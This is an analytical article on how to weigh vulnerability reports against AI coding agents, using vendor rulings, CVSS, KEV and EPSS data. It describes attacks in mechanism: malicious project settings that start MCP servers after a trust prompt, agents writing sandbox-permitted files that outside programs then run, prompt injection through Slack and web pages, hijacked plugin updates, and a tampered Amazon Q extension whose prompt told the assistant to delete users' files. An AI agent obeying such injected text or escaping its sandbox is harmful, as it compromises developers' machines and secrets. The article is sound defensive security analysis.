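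The rejection was also hard to reconcile with Cursor's response to CurXecute, a vulnerability in which the hostile text arrived through a Slack MCP server. Cursor fixed CurXecute in 2025 and published an advisory for it. The same research group was involved in both cases, since Cato AI Labs used to be the research department of Aim Security.

A first rejection may come from whoever sorts incoming reports rather than the people who design the product. In this case, the same evidence was first rejected as "outside the threat model" and later rated critical, although the software hadn't changed. A rejection that has survived an appeal to the vendor's security team is much better evidence than one that hasn't.

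### TrustFall and the meaning of "trust this folder"

Anthropic's position is stronger in a dispute from May 2026. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a project can include settings that both define an MCP server and approve it. Once the developer accepts the prompt to trust the folder, the tool starts the server without any action by the model. The server can be any program the project's author chose, and it runs with all of the developer's privileges. Adversa AI confirmed this in four command-line tools, all of which preselect the option to trust.

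| Tool | Does the trust prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Anthropic declined the report. It considers accepting the trust prompt to be consent to the project's whole configuration, including any MCP servers. The company contrasted TrustFall with CVE-2025-59536, a 2025 Claude Code flaw in which a project's commands ran before the prompt. In Anthropic's view, that flaw broke the trust boundary, while TrustFall is intended behavior because the user has already consented.

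Anthropic has applied this rule consistently. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* reports two more issues that let an attacker run code before the user clicked "trust", and Anthropic patched both. Anthropic also fixed a flaw that let a malicious project pass itself off as a folder the victim had already trusted. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068* notes that the attacker had to know or guess that folder's location.

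Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to set that boundary but argues that developers don't know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt included a warning that a project's MCP settings could run code, and an option to trust the folder with MCP switched off. The newer prompt includes a question about whether the user created or trusts the project, and a notice that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

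Users who consent to that wording are better informed than those in GhostApproval, because it mentions execution and doesn't name a false target. But the word "here" suggests that the effects stay in the folder, when an MCP server can read saved keys and other projects. The missing warning is the hardest fact for Anthropic to defend, since the older prompt had shown that a clearer explanation was practical.

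Adversa AI also found that Claude Code shows a separate red warning, with refusal as the default, when a project's settings would switch off permission checks for the model's own tools. It shows no such warning when a project starts its own MCP server, although the server can act without the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that extra protection for one doesn't mean the other lacks a boundary. This is a fair answer to a claim that the boundary is broken, but it doesn't explain why the user gets less information about the more powerful setting.

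#### Amazon's opposite ruling

Amazon issued a CVE for very similar behaviour in Amazon Q Developer, which also started MCP servers from a file in the project. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* rates the flaw high. Amazon responded by adding a prompt that shows the server and asks for consent.

The two accounts of this flaw conflict on the most important point, whether the user must first trust the workspace. Wiz found no check for workspace trust, but Amazon's bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), states that the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". If Amazon is right, it treated behavior that Anthropic considers normal as a vulnerability. A scanner would then flag an old copy of Amazon Q but not a copy of Claude Code that did much the same thing.

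#### When nobody sees the prompt

Anthropic's argument from consent doesn't work for automated jobs. Claude Code has no screen to show a trust prompt when it runs through its official GitHub Action, and the action enables the project's MCP servers automatically. In Adversa AI's test on its own project, a pull request could start a server and collect the job's secrets with no human involvement.

An organisation that chooses to run an automated job on strangers' pull requests hasn't agreed to the contents of each one. Google gave similar behaviour in Gemini CLI a severity rating of 10.0 in April. The ruling on TrustFall may therefore be reasonable for a developer at a keyboard but not for a job that accepts strangers' code.

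### Google accepts a flaw but lowers its rating

A vendor can also agree that a boundary failed and still dispute how much it matters. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven findings by Pillar Security in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file it was allowed to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox then ran or loaded that file. For example, Cursor's Python extension would run a copy of Python that the agent had altered.

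OpenAI fixed a flaw in Codex's list of safe commands and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. Cursor fixed the findings that affected it. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid vulnerabilities but downgraded both because it considered them difficult to exploit. For one, it said the attacker would need social engineering or a victim who trusted a project containing a hidden prompt injection. Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google "moved on".

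Google's reasoning is easier to check than a rejection based on a threat model, because Google named the obstacles to an attack and readers can compare them with their own team's habits. If a team often opens strangers' projects, one of those obstacles is already gone. Google was also deciding how to treat a bounty report rather than assigning a CVSS score, so readers can't infer from "downgraded" how many points the flaw should lose.

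In one of the two Antigravity findings, the agent could write to a file of tasks that the editor would later run. Amazon had issued a CVE in June for a similar weakness in its own editor (GCVE, *Kiro IDE Insufficient File Write Restrictions to Execution-Sensitive Paths*, 2026).

Scores for the accepted findings also depend on which attack route the analyst assumes. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) lists a score of 8.5 for one of Pillar's Cursor findings, with a Local attack vector and Passive interaction. But the description covers both a malicious project and a file that the agent created. If an instruction on a web page led the agent to create the file, the attack would look much more like DuneSlide, which scored 9.3.

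### How older editors drew the line

These questions arose for code editors before they had agents. In 2021, Sonar found that Visual Studio Code ran Git as soon as a user opened a folder, before the workspace trust prompt appeared, so Git settings in a malicious folder could run a command. GitSpawn used the same method in 2026, and delivering the folder was equally difficult.

Microsoft issued CVE-2021-43891 and stopped the Git extension from running in untrusted folders. OSV's *CVE-2021-43891* (2021) lists a score of 7.8 and the same CVSS 3.1 vector later used for Amazon's symlink flaw. JetBrains also issued a CVE for its editors. GitHub accepted the risk in its editor Atom, which had no trust feature. Git's maintainers concluded that users would have to change what they expected from the tool.

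These rulings depended partly on what each product's developers had promised. Microsoft had told users that a project couldn't do anything risky until they trusted it, while Atom's developers had made no such promise. Atom's users still faced the same attack, but had no CVE to warn them.

Microsoft's precedent supports Anthropic on TrustFall, at least when a developer is at the keyboard. Microsoft clearly documented that a malicious project could still compromise a machine once the user had trusted it. The precedent supports Anthropic less on GhostApproval, because Microsoft's trust prompt wasn't followed by a second prompt with misleading information.

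Older cases also show that a broken trust boundary doesn't have to be critical. Askar found a way to run code in Visual Studio Code from a folder the user hadn't trusted. Microsoft fixed the flaw but rated it moderate and paid no bounty. Bounties are an unreliable guide to severity. Microsoft paid researchers $30,000 for a group of editor bugs that included CVE-2021-43891, and SC Media's *VSCode Vulnerabilities* describes the payment as a mistake.

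Sonar's *Visual Studio Code Security* notes that "there's no standard threat model" for developer tools. A reader therefore can't look up the correct ruling, but can check the vendor's reasoning against the vendor's product.

### Three tests

The easiest test is whether the action came before consent. A reader can compare when the file changed or the command ran with when the developer could refuse. An Undo button doesn't count as consent, because an attacker may already have used the access by the time anyone clicks it. Consent to something else doesn't count either. A developer who asks an agent to summarise a web page hasn't agreed to let it follow instructions on that page.

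If the developer did agree first, the next test is whether the consent was informed. Comparing the words on the screen with what happened shows whether a careful person who read all of them could have spotted the danger. Ignoring an accurate warning is still a choice, but a developer who is shown the wrong filename hasn't given informed consent. Vendors have accepted this principle before. In 2025, Cursor published a CVE for an installation dialog that hid part of the command it would run.

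The last test is whether the attack crossed a boundary that the vendor had documented. The best evidence is a security page from before the vulnerability was reported, since vendors revise these pages, as Anthropic did between June and November. Statements that use words such as "cannot", "only" and "confined" are promises. An attack that works because somebody ignored advice, such as a recommendation to use trusted projects, may not break any promise.

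| Case | Did the action come before consent? | Was the consent informed? | Did it cross a documented boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code, CVE-2021-43891 | Yes | There was none | Yes, workspace trust |
| GhostApproval in Amazon Q | Yes | There was none | Yes, Amazon refers to a "workspace trust boundary" |
| GhostApproval in Claude Code | No | No | Yes, by the wording of June 2026 |
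| DuneSlide | Yes | There was none | Yes, the sandbox |
| TrustFall, developer present | No | Partly | Probably not |
| TrustFall, automated job | Yes | There was none | Unclear |

Failing any one of these tests is a good reason to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability, even if the vendor refuses to, but it is not a reason to call it critical. GhostApproval in Claude Code fails two of the tests, but the attacker still needs a developer to open the project, ask for help and approve an edit, which suggests a score of about 8.4.

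A vendor may also be right to reject a report even when it describes a real danger to some users. A rejected report often has no CVE, so a scanner won't flag the problem, and users may have to change a setting instead of waiting for a patch. For TrustFall, Adversa AI recommends a managed settings file that blocks MCP servers defined by projects. A malicious project can't override that file, so the protection doesn't depend on how a developer answers the trust prompt.

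## Checking whether anyone has been attacked this way

A high score shows how much damage an attack could do, and a broken promise by the vendor shows who is at fault, but neither shows that anyone has carried out the attack. The usual places to check are CISA's KEV catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have exploited, and EPSS, which forecasts exploitation. Both get much of their evidence from software that attackers can reach over the internet, but most AI coding tools run on a developer's laptop.

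### What KEV and EPSS count

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw to KEV. The flaw must have a CVE, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and users must have a clear remedy, such as an update. Exploitation means running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, and so do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to attract attackers. Scanning, research and proofs of concept don't count. SecurityWeek reports that CISA buys threat intelligence from commercial services.

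An entry in KEV is therefore good evidence of a real attack or attempt, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that there were none. TrustFall has no CVE because Anthropic considers the behaviour intended, so it couldn't enter KEV however many developers it harmed. The 43 hidden instructions that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub were real attempts to attack coding agents, but they couldn't enter KEV either, because a hidden instruction isn't a CVE.

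CISA also misses attacks on flaws that do have CVEs. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of them, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited flaws for the same six months, compared with 82 in KEV.

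EPSS forecasts exploitation activity for every published CVE. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* defines this activity as evidence that someone attempted exploitation, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The evidence comes from honeypots, network sensors and detection software on individual machines. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* adds that scanning would probably set off a sensor, although KEV does not count scanning as exploitation. F5 Labs contributes records of internet-wide scanning and attempted attacks to the EPSS data.

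| | KEV | EPSS |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A list of flaws that attackers have used or tried to use | A forecast for the next 30 days |
| Does a failed attempt count? | Yes | Yes |
| Does scanning count? | No | Probably, if it matches a sensor's signature |
| Does a public demonstration count? | No | Not as an attack, but it can raise the forecast |
| What it can't cover | Flaws with no CVE or no remedy, and attacks CISA doesn't hear about | Flaws with no CVE |

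### CurXecute's estimate rose more than twentyfold

vuln.today's *Cursor CVE-2025-54135* (2025) lists an EPSS estimate of 0.08% for CurXecute, beside an analysis dated 28 March 2026. By 19 October, the estimate in GCVE was 1.81%. NVD's severity score was 9.8 throughout.

Most of the increase happened on one day. *CVE-2025-54135*, on the tracking site cvelogic, lists past values of 0.16% on 30 May, 0.37% on 1 June and 1.72% on 15 June. According to the site, the last jump indicates "growing attacker interest".

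A change in the forecasting model is a better explanation. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives 15 June as the release date for version 5 of the model, which the company trains and runs. The new version adjusts the probabilities to match observed exploitation more closely and is better at recognising published exploit code that signals a higher risk. Estimates for unrelated flaws moved in both directions on the same day. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows a rise from 0.09% to 0.69%, and its *CVE-2025-5813* shows a fall from 0.52% to 0.23%.

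The newer figure is still probably better. Empirical Security tested both versions on the same data from May 2026, using a measure on which random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. So the earlier estimate may have been too low, and the risk to users of old copies of Cursor may have been about the same in March as in October. The smaller rise on 1 June came before the new version, so it must have had another cause.

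### Two Claude Code flaws at 30% and 23%

Expel lists much higher EPSS estimates for two flaws in Claude Code, both exploitable before the trust prompt. CVE-2025-59536, at 30.23%, let a project's commands run. CVE-2026-21852, at 22.97%, let a malicious project obtain the user's Anthropic API key, a secret that gives programs access to the user's account.

| | CurXecute | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
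|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's severity score | 8.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| NVD's severity score | 9.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Last EPSS estimate found before version 5 | 0.37% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| EPSS estimate in October 2026 | 1.81% | 24.9% | 27.9% |

The October EPSS figures for the Claude Code flaws, from GCVE (2025) and GCVE (2026), are higher than those for about 98% of all vulnerabilities. They are evidence against the view that attackers have no interest in tools on developers' machines. They also show how poorly severity predicts the likelihood of exploitation here. Neither flaw is critical, and GitHub rated one only medium, yet each has an estimated likelihood of exploitation around 14 or 15 times that of CurXecute.

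But the high estimates also came from the new model. cvelogic shows CVE-2025-59536 rising from 0.04% to 29.29% on 15 June. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) lists the second flaw at 0.04% in February. These histories show no sign of a wave of attacks in June.

Public exploit code may explain part of the difference between the tools. Expel links to a public demonstration for CVE-2026-21852, while vuln.today records none for CurXecute. But such code is becoming a less reliable signal. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers and linked much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or didn't work. Version 5 should better distinguish useful code from the rest, but Empirical Security gives no separate results for coding tools.

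In an older critique, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, argued that EPSS is useful to an organisation only if its data come from an environment similar to the organisation's own. This applies to both high and low estimates. Network sensors can recognise a malicious request to a server, but they have little to recognise when a malicious project reaches Claude Code as an ordinary download. Detection software on the laptop might notice the resulting command, but EPSS's estimates for coding tools probably depend more on how attackers treat other software than on observed attacks on these tools.

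### What Expel's 4.2% measures

Expel's August 2026 analysis covers more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs, and its headline figure is that 4.2% have evidence of exploitation. That figure seems to describe only the ten products Expel selected for closer study, not everything it tracks. Expel's table lists 770 CVEs for those products and marks 33 as having exploit evidence, which is 4.3% of 770 but only 2.6% of 1,250.

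More CVEs could have similar evidence, because Expel seems to have stopped at three for every product except Langflow. The total number of CVEs is also uncertain, because Expel lists 82 for LangChain in one place and 55 in another.

The bigger problem is that Expel counts demonstrations and changes in EPSS estimates alongside actual attacks. The jump on 15 June came from a software update, so it isn't evidence of an attack. One of Claude's three "exploited" CVEs has an EPSS estimate of 0.97%.

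Demonstrations are far more common than attacks. Flashpoint found public or working exploit code for roughly 4,100 (19%) of the 21,667 vulnerabilities it collected in the first half of 2026. It counted 239 flaws under active exploitation in the same period.

Expel's page also gives a stricter figure of eleven AI-related CVEs in KEV, which is 0.9% of 1,250. The best current comparison for vulnerabilities of every kind is Garrity's 1.4%.

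| Figure | What the numerator counts | What the denominator counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (Expel's headline) | 33 CVEs with evidence that includes demonstrations and forecasts | Apparently 770 CVEs in ten AI products |
| 2.6% | The same 33 CVEs | 1,250 AI-related CVEs |
| 0.9% | 11 AI-related CVEs in KEV | 1,250 AI-related CVEs |
| 1.4% (Garrity) | 495 flaws of any age newly added to VulnCheck's catalogue | All CVEs published in the first half of 2026 |

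We can't tell from these numbers whether AI products attract more attacks than other software. KEV is much narrower than VulnCheck's catalogue. Garrity counts 28 newly exploited flaws in AI systems for the first half of 2026, while Expel's list has only five that CISA added to KEV in those months.

Garrity's 1.4% also isn't the chance that a new CVE will eventually be exploited, because many of the 495 flaws were published years earlier and attackers may still exploit many of the new CVEs. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen mainly because the number of CVEs has grown so fast. In the latest six months it grew by 45%, compared with 10% for exploited flaws. The share is larger over a longer period. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* reports observed exploitation of more than 18,000 CVEs, about 5.7% of the roughly 318,000 that EPSS scores, although Empirical Security may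 count activity that CISA would leave out.

### Exposed servers and developers' laptops

None of Expel's eleven KEV entries is for an AI coding tool. Six are for Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, and two are for LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different AI models. The other three are for Ray and MLflow, which developers use to run and manage machine learning work, and Trivy, a security scanner.

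Attackers can find a Langflow server by searching the internet, and several of its flaws let them run code without logging in. Nobody at the victim's company has to open a project or prompt an agent. Expel lists EPSS estimates of 100% and 99.84% for two of these flaws. Garrity describes attackers who broke into Langflow, collected credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move to other machines. Lazzaro reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw several groups use a Langflow flaw to steal credentials and install malware.

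VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists the AI products that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, including Langflow, LiteLLM, Ollama, n8n and OpenClaw (a personal assistant that can run commands). It doesn't list Cursor, Claude Code or GitHub Copilot.

This supports Expel's view that attackers concentrate on a small part of the AI market. It is weaker evidence that the coding tools are safe, because the organizations that look for attacks also concentrate on servers. Patchstack, which was first to report more of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data than any other source, is known for its work on WordPress plugins. VulnCheck's decoys are real vulnerable machines on which attackers can try their exploits, but to attract most of the attacks in the earlier sections, a decoy would need to act like a developer by opening strangers' projects and giving an agent work.

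Garrity's one contrary finding is that in early 2026, developer tools were among the product categories that attackers exploited soonest after a vulnerability's publication. The category isn't limited to AI tools or to software on laptops, so the finding shows attackers' interest in developers more than in coding agents.

### Attacks on developer tools

Attackers have reached developers through their tools, but in the following cases they didn't need the kind of flaw researchers had been reporting. For each case, it helps to ask what the attackers exploited and what harm followed.

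#### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

A hacker altered the official Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code and added a prompt that told the assistant to delete users' files and disrupt their Amazon cloud services. The altered version passed Amazon's checks and stayed available for two days, Lazzaro reports.

The weakness was in how Amazon managed and released its code, and Amazon described it as a known issue in two open-source repositories. A developer could have received the malicious prompt through a normal update, without opening a suspicious project or connecting an MCP server. Amazon said that "no customer resources were impacted", and the hacker reportedly wanted to expose poor security rather than destroy anything. The case shows that an attacker could get hostile instructions into a widely used coding tool, but it isn't evidence of damage to customers.

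#### A fake Cursor extension, 2025

Zak Cole, a core developer of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, lost the contents of a crypto wallet after installing a malicious Cursor extension that he mistook for a legitimate one. Lazzaro points out that any malicious software could have stolen the funds. Neither fixing CurXecute nor giving it a more accurate CVSS score would have prevented the theft.

#### Nx Console, May 2026

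Nx Console is an editor extension for the Nx build tools, which many developers use to manage large projects. On 19 May 2026, a malicious version was available on Microsoft's extension marketplace for about 18 minutes. CVE-2026-48027 is the record for this incident. The vulnerability list published alongside Santander Pelaez's *Reconstructing an Akira Ransomware Kill Chain from Perimeter and Endpoint Logs* (2026) gives it a score of 9.8 and a KEV entry date of 27 May.

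The attack created the vulnerable version, and the CVE and its score came afterwards, so this isn't the missing example of a critical rating followed by a real attack. The listing doesn't describe any harm to users, and KEV's rules don't require an attack to succeed. Expel's KEV list has a similar record for Trivy, described as "embedded malicious code". Such records show that attackers target the software developers install, but not that they use the critical flaws researchers find in it.

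#### Which route attackers chose

In all three cases, the attacker put malicious material into something developers install. This avoids the hardest step in many attacks on coding tools, which is persuading a developer to open a particular project or point an agent at a particular message. A poisoned extension comes through a channel developers already trust and can reach many of them at once.

These three cases are too few to show how often attackers choose each route. They are also all attacks that someone noticed, and a malicious file is easier to notice on a public marketplace than in one company's private chat channel. Other attacks on or through developer tools involved the Nx packages in August 2025 and the coding agent Cline in February 2026.

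### How much an empty record is worth

CurXecute isn't in KEV, according to vuln.today. CISA recorded its exploitation status as "none" about 14 hours after GitHub published the CVE, and GCVE's copy of the record still had that entry in October 2026. For CVE-2026-21852, CISA made the same entry 52 minutes after publication. CISA made both entries too early for them to reflect long-term monitoring.

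#### Logs

An attack through a coding tool can leave few traces. The tool runs the attacker's command with the developer's privileges, and developers and their agents routinely run unusual commands. An investigator needs a record of which program started each command and what the agent had just read to tell the attacker's commands from legitimate ones.

Many companies don't keep detailed records of activity on their machines and networks. Santander Pelaez investigated a ransomware attack at a mid-sized organisation that had only firewall logs and Windows event logs from five servers. It had no endpoint detection software, which records what programs do on each machine, and no record of web traffic. Santander Pelaez calls this a representative starting point for many small and mid-sized organisations. The logs were enough to trace an intruder who came in through the company's remote access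 system. They would have been much less useful for investigating a key stolen from a developer's laptop, where the first sign might be a strange login to a cloud service weeks later.

The company might then report a stolen password without learning that a coding tool had leaked it. Empirical Security similarly says that "no observed activity" on its own sensors means only "we did not see it".

#### Automatic updates

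There may be no recorded attacks because updates prevented them. Anthropic automatically delivered the fixes for both Claude Code flaws to users with standard settings. An attacker who started work after the flaws were published would have found few vulnerable copies, and so would have had less to gain from trying.

A lack of attacks after a fast update is partly due to the update itself, so it is little evidence of what would have happened to users on the old version. Teams that switch off automatic updates can't count on the same protection. EPSS doesn't distinguish between updated and outdated targets, since it counts an attempt as activity even if every target has the fix.

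#### AI and the speed of attacks

Attackers can now use AI to write exploits, so a first year with few or no attacks may be a poor guide to the second. Rapid7 (2026) argues that AI is already helping attackers exploit known weaknesses faster. Garrity's data only partly support this. The median time from a CVE's publication to its entry in VulnCheck's catalogue fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200, close to the figures for the two previous years, even though there were far more flaws to exploit.

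So far, attackers haven't favoured flaws found with AI. Garrity matched 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's catalogue and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. The data end in June 2026, and both trends could change as models improve.

Faster exploit writing may matter less for coding tools than elsewhere. A hidden instruction is ordinary text, and a malicious settings file can be very short. Getting either one to a developer's agent is usually harder than writing it. AI would increase the risk more if it helped attackers create convincing projects and messages for thousands of developers.

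#### Time since disclosure

Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of the flaws that attackers eventually exploit are first attacked within about 139 days of publication. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, about 39% had evidence of exploitation within 31 days and 70% within a year, but 11% took more than four years.

GitSpawn became public in September 2026, so a lack of reported attacks by early December means little. CurXecute has been public for 16 months, and attackers have usually exploited a flaw by then if they ever will. A lack of reported attacks on CurXecute is therefore more reassuring, but only if someone would have noticed an attack.

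A rough calculation shows how much the two factors matter. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 2% of flaws like CurXecute, and 70% of those attacks would have begun by now. Suppose also that KEV lists 20% of the flaws under attack, which is close to CISA's 12 out of 61 but probably high for tools on laptops.

```
Chance of no KEV entry, if attackers do exploit the flaw
  = 1 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.86

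Chance that attackers exploit the flaw, given no KEV entry
  = (0.02 × 0.86) / (0.02 × 0.86 + 0.98) = 0.017
```

The missing entry lowers the estimate from 2% to 1.7%. If KEV listed every exploited flaw, the estimate would fall to 0.6%. For a flaw only 31 days old, 39% replaces 70%, and the missing entry lowers the estimate from 2% to just over 1.8%.

A company can learn more from its own records than from KEV if it logs its agents' commands and file changes. If it finds nothing unusual in the logs from the period when it ran the vulnerable version, it has direct evidence about its own machines. Without such logs, it has only the public record, which would probably be empty whether or not the company had been attacked.

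## Allowing for who gains from a high or low rating

There are few recorded attacks on AI coding tools, so most people learn about a flaw from the researcher who found it, the vendor who fixed it or a news story based on one of them. Each may gain from a high or low rating. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that any claim is false.

### What each party stands to gain

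*Narratives Mislead* notes that bounty rewards typically grow with severity, so researchers often earn more from a higher rating. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, explains in daniel.haxx.se's *CVSS is dead to us* that curl based its rewards on its own four severity levels. A lower rating can mean no reward. Microsoft paid Askar nothing for the Visual Studio Code flaw it rated moderate. Researchers can't set their own reward, because the vendor or bounty programme decides whether to accept the rating, but nobody has to accept a rating before a researcher publishes it in a blog post.

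Security companies use research to attract customers. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* announces a flaw in four coding agents on a page that also invites readers to book a demonstration of AIR's products. It adds that companies using two of those products "were not affected".

News sites gain readers from alarming headlines. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reported "critical flaws" that the security company Novee had found in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Claude Code* (2026), on the Nixpkgs security tracker, lists one of Novee's findings in Claude Code, a possible data leak, with a score of only 6.0, or medium. According to the advisory reproduced by GitLab, an attacker needed a way to get untrusted content to the model. "Critical" fits Novee's Gemini CLI finding, which Google scored 10.0, but a reader of the headline could easily apply it to all three companies' tools.

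Vendors can avoid a bounty payment, bad publicity and awkward questions from customers by giving a low rating or rejecting a report. The one advantage of a high rating for them is that customers update sooner.

NVD and CISA don't sell protection or collect bounties, but their analysts may still lean towards high scores if they expect more blame for missing a dangerous flaw than for overrating a minor one.

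### Eight language models and 240 bounty reports

*Narratives Mislead*, published in October 2026, tests how well language models can rate bounty reports, a job companies increasingly consider giving them. It shows how a report's wording can push a reader towards a high score, though it doesn't measure exaggeration by researchers.

The study used 240 public reports from Huntr for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on a full CVSS vector. Eight models scored the reports using up to four prompt styles, for 30 combinations in all. The best combinations put 49.58% of the reports (119 of 240) in the right severity band. Calling every report "medium" would have got 94 right. Training a small model on other bounty reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but that figure is optimistic because the study's researchers chose the training setup using the same 240 reports.

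Every combination overrated at least 45.4% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91.0%. The lower figure is weak evidence of a bias toward high ratings, because a scorer that erred equally in both directions and seldom matched the agreed score exactly would also overrate almost half the reports. One combination underrated 47.9%, so its errors must have been nearly balanced.

The minor flaws are better evidence that ratings are pushed upward. The agreed rating was "low" for 25 reports, and when the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of them "low". *Narratives Mislead* offers a sensible explanation. A high score needs only one plausible route to serious damage, while a low score needs evidence that no such route exists, and reports rarely include that.

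The models didn't overuse "critical" in the same way. The agreed rating was critical for 43 reports, and in the same test the models used the label between 2 and 46 times. They mostly overrated minor flaws as medium or high.

#### Three confusions

The researchers looked closely at the models' reasoning on four reports and found three recurring mistakes, each of which raised the score.

The models rated possible damage as if it had been demonstrated. One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files and mentioned ways the attacker might then gain further access. The agreed vector recorded no loss of confidentiality because the flaw itself disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated that loss as High.

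The models also rated Scope as Changed because the damage was severe, even where the attack crossed no security boundary. In one example, the CVSS 3.0 specification rates Scope as Unchanged for a Microsoft Word flaw that lets an attacker compromise the computer's system files, but all eight models rated it as Changed.

The models also treated missing information as the worst case. They often flagged a report as incomplete and then gave it a higher score. *Narratives Mislead* counts this as an error because CVSS treats missing information as unknown, but NVD's analysts do much the same as the models, as a matter of policy.

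#### Separating the evidence from the claims

The researchers then rewrote four reports, three of which they had already studied closely, to separate the effects someone had observed from the consequences the reporter claimed. One report described a missing password check when a user changed an account's email address. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 6.1 after reading the original, reasoning that an attacker could take over the account, and 4.2 after reading the rewrite. An earlier rewrite, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, led to a score of 2.4, so the wording of the rewrite also affected the result.

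The reporter had never claimed a takeover, so the model added it without any exaggeration to prompt it. The people who agreed the official Huntr score also counted a takeover and gave the flaw 8.1, while NVD gave it 3.5. A score can therefore be generous even when the vendor has agreed to it. The two published scores differed for three of the four reports, and NVD's was higher in one of them (9.8 against 9.4).

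None of this shows that researchers are dishonest. The phrase "could lead to remote code execution" may be true and still mislead a reader who takes it as a finding. The study also has no comparison group of reports written with no reward on offer, so it can't show whether money changes the wording.

The eight models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were old by 2026, so the accuracy figures shouldn't be applied to current models. Opus 5.5 scored only the four reports in the rewriting test. Unlike some of the older models, it calculated every score correctly, but it still inferred the takeover.

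People can separate evidence from claims in the same way when they read a researcher's announcement. One list should hold what the demonstration did and what ability that gave the attacker, and another should hold everything the author says could follow. The vector should normally be based on the first list. *Narratives Mislead* acknowledges that CVSS doesn't define exactly where to draw this line, and counting only the literal effect of a demonstration can make a score too low. For example, a researcher may prove that commands will run by using a harmless one, such as creating an empty file, but the score should reflect the attacker's ability to run any command.

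### Plugin4Shell's claims and its prerequisites

AIR published Plugin4Shell on 17 September 2026. The name recalls Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021 that let strangers take over many internet servers by sending them a short piece of text. Plugin4Shell gives an attacker similar control of a developer's machine but is harder to exploit.

Coding agents can install plugins from online marketplaces. A marketplace can "pin" a plugin to one exact version of its code so that it can't change after someone has reviewed it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked what they received. Anyone who controlled the repository where a plugin's code is stored could make an agent install different code while the pin still appeared to work.

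| Claim in AIR's announcement | What the facts support |
|---|---|
| "Zero-click" | True at the moment of attack if plugins update automatically, but the victim must already have a suitable plugin installed |
| "Millions of agents affected" | Many people may have used a vulnerable agent, but an attacker can reach only those with a plugin whose repository the attacker controls |
| "High-severity" | Reasonable, although there was no CVE or official score in September |
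| The "first supply chain vulnerability" of AI agents | Hard to reconcile with AIR's own earlier report of 925 hijacked add-ons |

Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace a harmless plugin without the developer doing anything, so "zero-click" is a fair description for those two agents. It is less clearly fair if a developer has to install or update the plugin by hand.

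Other companies use "zero-click" more loosely. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, from Cymulate, which sells security testing, describes an attack as zero-click when it is "triggered simply by using the tool" to search the web. Under CVSS 4.0, a search the developer requested would probably count as Passive interaction rather than None. Someone who reads "zero-click" in a headline should check whether the attack works while the victim is away from the keyboard.

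#### Control of the repository

The attacker mainly needs control of a plugin's repository. As Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out, the attacker could be a dishonest author, someone with a maintainer's stolen account, or the new owner of an abandoned project. The marketplace doesn't have to be at fault.

By AIR's own account, the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot also depends on a kind of name that GitHub doesn't allow in a repository, so the plugin must be hosted elsewhere. Gemini CLI's version of the flaw doesn't have this limit. A team that installs plugins only from GitHub was therefore much less exposed than "millions of agents" suggests, unless it used Gemini CLI.

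The prerequisite is still realistic, because some attackers already publish malicious add-ons. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills, another type of add-on for agents, that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 640. AIR reports that its own experimental malicious skill gained control of more than 26,000 agents, but AIR sells protection against such attacks.

#### A score for Plugin4Shell

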